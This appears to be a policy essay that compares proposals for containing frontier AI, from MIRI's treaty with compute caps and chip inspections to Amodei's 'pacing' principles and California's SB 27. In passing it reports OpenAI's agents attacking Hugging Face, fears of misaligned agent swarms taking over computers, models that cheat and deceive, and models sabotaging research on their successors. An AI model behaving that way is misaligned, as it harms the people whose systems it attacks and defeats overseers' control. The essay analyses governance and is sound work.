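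If the United States refuses to join, other countries could require companies to follow such rules in order to sell in their markets, much as members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with outsiders. Aguirre wants governments to exclude AI companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Exclusion would put pressure on companies with many foreign customers, but it would also cut those countries off from some of the best models. It would do little to restrain a model that a government built for its own use.

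## What containing AI would require

To restrain AI itself, and not only set up hotlines, governments would have to decide what to limit, how to measure it, who would check compliance, and how to respond to violations. Published proposals range from banning the training of any model as large as DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released for free in January 2025, to leaving development mostly alone and preparing for the consequences.

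### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Its researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, would most likely end in catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards it, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI.

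The draft treaty sorts training runs by size:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone could train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval and inspectors would monitor the run.
- Above 10^24, nobody could train at all.
- Developers could put no more than 10^23 operations into the later stages of training, which stops them from steadily improving a model they already have.

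Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move the hardware to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

The treaty would also restrict research, including work on more efficient chips, on training a model across scattered sites, and on algorithms that let developers train models with much less computation. Without these restrictions, the training cap would soon become ineffective. If training became six times more efficient each year, then after about 2.6 years a developer could match the performance of a 10^26-operation model without exceeding the cap.

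A technical body would track chips, inspect sites and revise the thresholds. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would sit above it and make decisions unanimously. Penalties would start with extra monitoring and escalate to sanctions, then the surrender of chips. As a last resort, members could launch a limited cyber or military attack on a site developing superintelligence. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but the others could use those months to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

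Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that Britain first ban superintelligence development at home and then build a coalition. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to pause advanced AI immediately and ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

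### A cap on training runs, from legal text to enforcement

The treaty's central rule fits in a sentence: nobody may train an AI model with more than 10^24 operations. Enforcing it takes several steps.

1. **Choose the number.** Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap low. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.
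2. **Define what counts.** Lawyers have to settle how developers count operations, or the ambiguities will become loopholes.
3. **Turn the number into hardware.** At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in 18 days, 10^23 in six months and 10^24 in five years. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring therefore can't realistically break the main cap, though it can cross the two lower lines.
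4. **Find the chips.** Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips, and inspectors at the factories would register new ones.
5. **Approve and watch each run.** A developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the operations needed. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to agree before training began. The technical body could ask for copies of the half-trained model and pause the run if they looked alarming.
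6. **Respond to a violation.** A country would have five days to answer an inquiry, and then the council would decide.

Setting a limit on training compute is easy, but the limit will be a guess until somebody works out how compute relates to danger. Finding the chips mostly takes investigation. Monitoring their use is harder because inspectors have to tell training from ordinary use, and no tested method does this against a government that is trying to cheat. Scher and colleagues propose starting with inspectors who have constant physical access to the chips, and later replacing some of the inspectors with tamper-resistant devices.

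The low cap gives inspectors more time. If a government hid 10,000 H100s in a building, the chips would pass 10^24 operations in under three days, before the deadline for answering an inquiry. But they would need nearly ten months to reach 10^26, the scale of the largest models of 2025, and inspectors could use that time to find the building. With a cap of 10^26, the run would not break the cap until the dangerous training was complete. This margin shrinks as algorithms improve, which is another reason for the limits on research.

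The last step seems the weakest. A company that broke the cap would face its own country's law, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself, because the two countries make up a council that must vote unanimously. The other country could then impose sanctions, withdraw or attack. It could have done roughly the same without a treaty, though with weaker evidence.

### Caps in the chips and liability in court

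Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would allow much larger models. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he objects to combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence in one system. AlphaFold predicts protein structures extremely well, but it can't do much else and doesn't pursue goals on its own. A system with all three properties could replace people altogether, and Aguirre wants to prevent anyone from building one that surpasses humans.

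He proposes a cap of 10^27 operations for training, a thousand times MIRI's, and another of 10^20 operations per second for running a model. The second cap, about the peak output of 100,000 H100s, would limit how fast a system can think and how many copies can work together. Security features in the chips would enforce both caps, so a cluster couldn't exceed them without permission. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave such features their lowest rating for readiness.

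The training cap has become looser since he proposed it, so somebody would have to keep lowering it. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, 10^27 operations in December 2026 can train a model that would have taken about 2 × 10^28 in March 2025. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, a tenth of the cap.

The rest of the plan relies on liability. A developer whose system combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if nobody could prove carelessness. Systems that clearly lacked at least one property would face lighter rules, which would give companies a financial reason to design tools that are narrow or that wait for instructions. This part needs no new hardware, and courts already apply strict liability to people who keep dangerous animals or use explosives. But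 a company can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it. Amodei also doesn't consider liability a complete solution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him asking for regulation "in addition to" product liability, and agrees.

### What "pacing the frontier" could mean

Supporters of pacing want AI to advance more slowly but not to stop. The term caught on in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, since each company and country was under too much pressure to do it alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic were among those who signed.

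In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further that September, saying companies must slow down now. One reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. He thought it had been driving much faster progress since about the summer. The other was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could take over computers across the internet.

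Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense when campaigners called for one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Today's models cheat and deceive, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them would greatly reduce the risk. This argument explains the purpose of a pause better than most calls for one do, but it assumes that lessons from these models will apply to more capable ones.

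People disagree about what "pacing" AI would involve. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht complains that "no one knows what that means" or how anyone would carry it out. He distinguishes limits on what goes into AI development, limits on how fast it may move, and safety standards that a developer must meet before continuing. People who want very different laws can therefore all sign the same letter. Leicht worries that if politicians become frightened before anyone has settled the details, they will do something crude, such as closing one or two laboratories.

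**Limits on inputs.** *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in August, is the most specific proposal for limiting inputs. It suggests that each company spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving only 5% for everything else, including secret work on making models more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share, so a company that used this share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its rivals. Auditors therefore wouldn't need to judge whether a project was really about safety. For an emergency, the paper offers a simpler rule that reserves all computing power for customers, which amounts to a pause.

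Leicht thinks companies could easily game such limits. One example is SB 27, a bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 8 December. From April 2027, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier research, but it doesn't yet give a percentage. It also exempts models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it but warn in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that companies could do their research with exempt models. Start-ups could also do the research as customers, outside the cap. Independent checks on how companies divide their computing power would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

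**Limits on speed** make a developer wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. SB 27 includes such a wait but, again, doesn't specify its length. Lifland and colleagues suggest about nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

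Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers a 14-day wait far too short (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits would total 12 weeks at 14 days each, about 18 months at 90 days each, and four and a half years at nine months each. The real delays would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. But each wait would still leave time to study a new model before it could influence its successor, perhaps by sabotaging the research.

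**Safety standards.** Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for legislation:

- Companies assess the risks of each frontier model when training or internal use begins, not just when they release it.
- A government agency, or testers it licenses, examines the models and can block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- The law sets a waiting period to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
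- An agency stops any model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

In September he also considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer. The second part of Parekh's *AI* (2026) describes the result as close to "a license to train", which seems right.

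The AI Futures Project would ideally cap risk, for example by barring any company from running more than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Over a year, that limit allows about an 11% chance (1 − 0.99^12). Assessors also have no past catastrophes from which to learn whether a risk they put at 1% is really 10%. Lifland and colleagues admit that such judgements are subjective, which would make it easier for an incompetent or hostile government to abuse the rule.

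On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own call for limits, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. It argues for keeping control in human hands while continuing to build smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss, and a model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Like loss, perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns in the later stages of training.

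Parekh says that OpenAI's essay names no enforcer and no waiting period. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September. But if companies can raise a limit whenever they judge their own safeguards sufficient, the limit will not restrain a company that judges them leniently.

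### Who would watch the companies

Most forms of pacing depend on someone knowing what a company does with its models in private. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in companies, from groups such as METR, which tests AI models, and giving them much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this in September and has begun working with some evaluators. The White House Accord also calls for outside evaluators, but it has no legal force.

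Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks. David Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up (Karpf, 2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). An evaluator invited by a company can report a problem but can't make the company fix it. Amodei's November principles partly address this objection, since he wants the law to require evaluators and wants an agency to have the power to stop a training run.

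Whether Congress will pass such a law is uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation. But Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House's response could be chilly. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, so California could go ahead in the meantime.

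### Koonin's alternative

Steven Koonin doubts that anyone could verify limits on AI development. He instead favours openness about what AI systems can do, stronger defences against misuse, and policies that influence which countries lead. He also wants narrow agreements on specific uses.

This plan has little to enforce. It sets no threshold that could go out of date, doesn't require inspectors to find hidden chips, and works to some extent even if rivals refuse to take part. It succeeds only if society can withstand whatever AI makes possible and the leading country keeps control of its own systems. If either condition fails, the plan offers no way to hold back a model that defenders aren't ready for.

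### What exists and what nobody knows how to do

The table compares the proposals part by part. "Exists" means someone already does it, "buildable" means the approach is known but needs work, and "unknown" means nobody knows how to do it reliably. The ratings are rough judgements.

| | MIRI's treaty | Aguirre's caps and liability | Pacing by law | Koonin's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety method | Unknown, but needed only to end the ban | Unknown above the cap | Unknown for the most capable models, and needed throughout | Exists for some attacks, unknown for loss of control |
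| Definition that stays current | Buildable: a technical body revises it | Buildable, if someone keeps lowering the caps | Buildable for shares of computing power, unknown for risk | Hardly needed |
| Controlled input | Buildable: chips | Buildable: chips with locks | Exists in part: a few companies own most of the computing power | Not part of the plan |
| Detection | Buildable for large sites, unknown for small ones and for theory | Buildable for large sites | Exists in part: evaluators and auditors | Exists for disclosures, unknown for secret projects |
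| Limits on copying | Buildable for new models, unknown for those already public | The same | Buildable: better security for weights | Not part of the plan |
| Reasons to comply | Unknown: neither great power wants it yet | Exists in part: courts | Buildable at home, unknown abroad | Exists: defence serves each country's own interest |

The treaty depends on detection and on states' willingness to comply, while pacing depends more on safety research. A ban can begin before anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe, because it doesn't permit superintelligence. Pacing lets companies continue once their safeguards are good enough, so someone must be able to judge whether they are. If nobody can, the agency must either refuse every model above the threshold, which turns pacing into a ban, or approve some on weak evidence.

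Barnett and colleagues graded 35 measures that plans for a halt might use and found no technological obstacle to 15 of them, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and protecting whistleblowers. Another 12 needed significant work, and eight had no working prototype. Most plans relied on some of those eight.

They also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips, which would avoid some of the hardest checks. Rival states can easily see whether a chip factory is running, and wouldn't need to know what any chip is doing. But the millions of AI chips already in use would keep working, and better algorithms would get more out of them each year.

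### Lost benefits and entrenched companies

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If more capable AI would find cures, each year that containment delays it could mean many such deaths. This is the most serious harm containment could do, and the people who would die can't be identified in advance.

Whether a treaty that delays AI would be worthwhile depends on numbers nobody knows, but invented ones show where people disagree. Suppose better AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year and a treaty delayed it by ten years. The delay would lead to 100 million deaths that AI could have prevented, equal to 1.25% of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive now, the treaty would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put that chance at around 10%, so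 reducing it by more than an eighth would be enough. Someone who puts the chance at 0.5% would reject the treaty even if it removed the danger completely. The calculation also assumes that researchers use the delay well.

The losses would be smaller under the milder plans, and even MIRI's treaty would permit specialised AI for uses such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would still sacrifice useful capabilities and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets.

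Limits might also protect the leading companies. Rod Trent calls "frontier" a word that "functions like a moat" (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Karpf notes that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay Anthropic's public share sale. Supporters of limits usually reply that the rules would exempt start-ups because they would apply only at the frontier, and that slowing the leaders gives others time to catch up.

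That reply works for limits on speed but less well for MIRI's cap, which would let people keep using existing models while forbidding anyone to train a new one of the same size. Companies that already owned such models would face no new competition except from open-weight models that were already public. A government could tax or regulate these companies' profits, as it does with electricity networks, but the treaty would have caused the lack of competition.

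### Surveillance and concentrated power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that containing technology might require watching everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but one might be a black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would use it, and ordinary policing would come too late to stop them.

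Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology could survive only with extremely effective preventive policing, strong global governance or both, depending on who could cause the disaster. As an extreme example, he describes everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software checks the video and audio for signs of forbidden work. He doesn't recommend building this now, and he discusses how a tyrant could misuse it. But he thinks people should weigh that danger against the possibility that someone invents such a technology.

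Frontier AI doesn't yet fit his example, because nobody can train it at home. Inspectors can watch chips and leave most people alone, but that may not last. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the treaty's 16-chip limit equals roughly 50 to 160 home computers. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, a capability that needs 16 H100s today would fit on one home computer in two to three years. Enforcing a ban would then mean inspecting people's homes. Barnett and colleagues sensibly conclude that waiting until dangerous AI exists would lead to much more invasive rules, if rules still worked at all.

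Restricting research intrudes on people sooner. The measures Barnett and colleagues list include tracking where key researchers live and work and monitoring their computers. MIRI cites the American doctrine that some nuclear information is "born secret", or classified from the moment anyone thinks of it, as a precedent. In 1996 an American court treated encryption source code as protected speech, and a court that took the same view of AI source code might not accept a "born secret" rule for algorithms.

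Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation sees a different danger in a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. According to Marketing AI Institute, he asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it, and argues that governments would therefore have to set up an official project to do so. The most powerful technology ever made would then belong to the institutions that also control armies and police, which Ball calls "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

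The objection applies to how a ban ends, because someone will have to be first, but not to a ban without exceptions, under which researchers can still learn a good deal from weaker models. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but think the present race creates more. A few people could gain enormous power with or without the treaty. The treaty at least lets two rival governments watch each other, although they could also collude.

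### Rivals who stay out

Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues agree that a halt by one country achieves little. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

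Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing the American frontier would slow the Chinese one too, because Chinese companies learn from American models by distilling them and might steal algorithms. They would start the slowdown in the United States and bring in other countries later. Their group's fuller plan, published in July, would make the path to superintelligence take perhaps a decade instead of a single year (Axios' *First look*, 2026). But the Chinese developers would still close part of the gap, and nobody has measured how much of their progress depends on American models.

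Amodei would rely on coordination among democracies, then seek an agreement with China while keeping export controls on chips. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a danger on the scale he describes doesn't stop at the coalition's border. It calls for the United Nations to develop verification and a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. That would bring in more countries, but the powers whose AI matters most could still refuse to take part.

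Under MIRI's plan to win over countries that refuse, the United States and China would first promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure with AI, then exchange warnings about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The hotline they agreed on in September is a small step in this direction. Other countries would get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and face sanctions if they didn't.

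Under the treaty, force is the last resort against a country that builds superintelligence anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a related 2025 plan by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on the threat of force from the start. Each great power deters the others from dangerous projects by being ready to sabotage them. Sabotage might work against a small country with one large data centre, but attacking a nuclear power could start the kind of war that MIRI hopes its treaty would prevent. A government would have to decide whether to take that risk based on an estimate of what was running inside a building.
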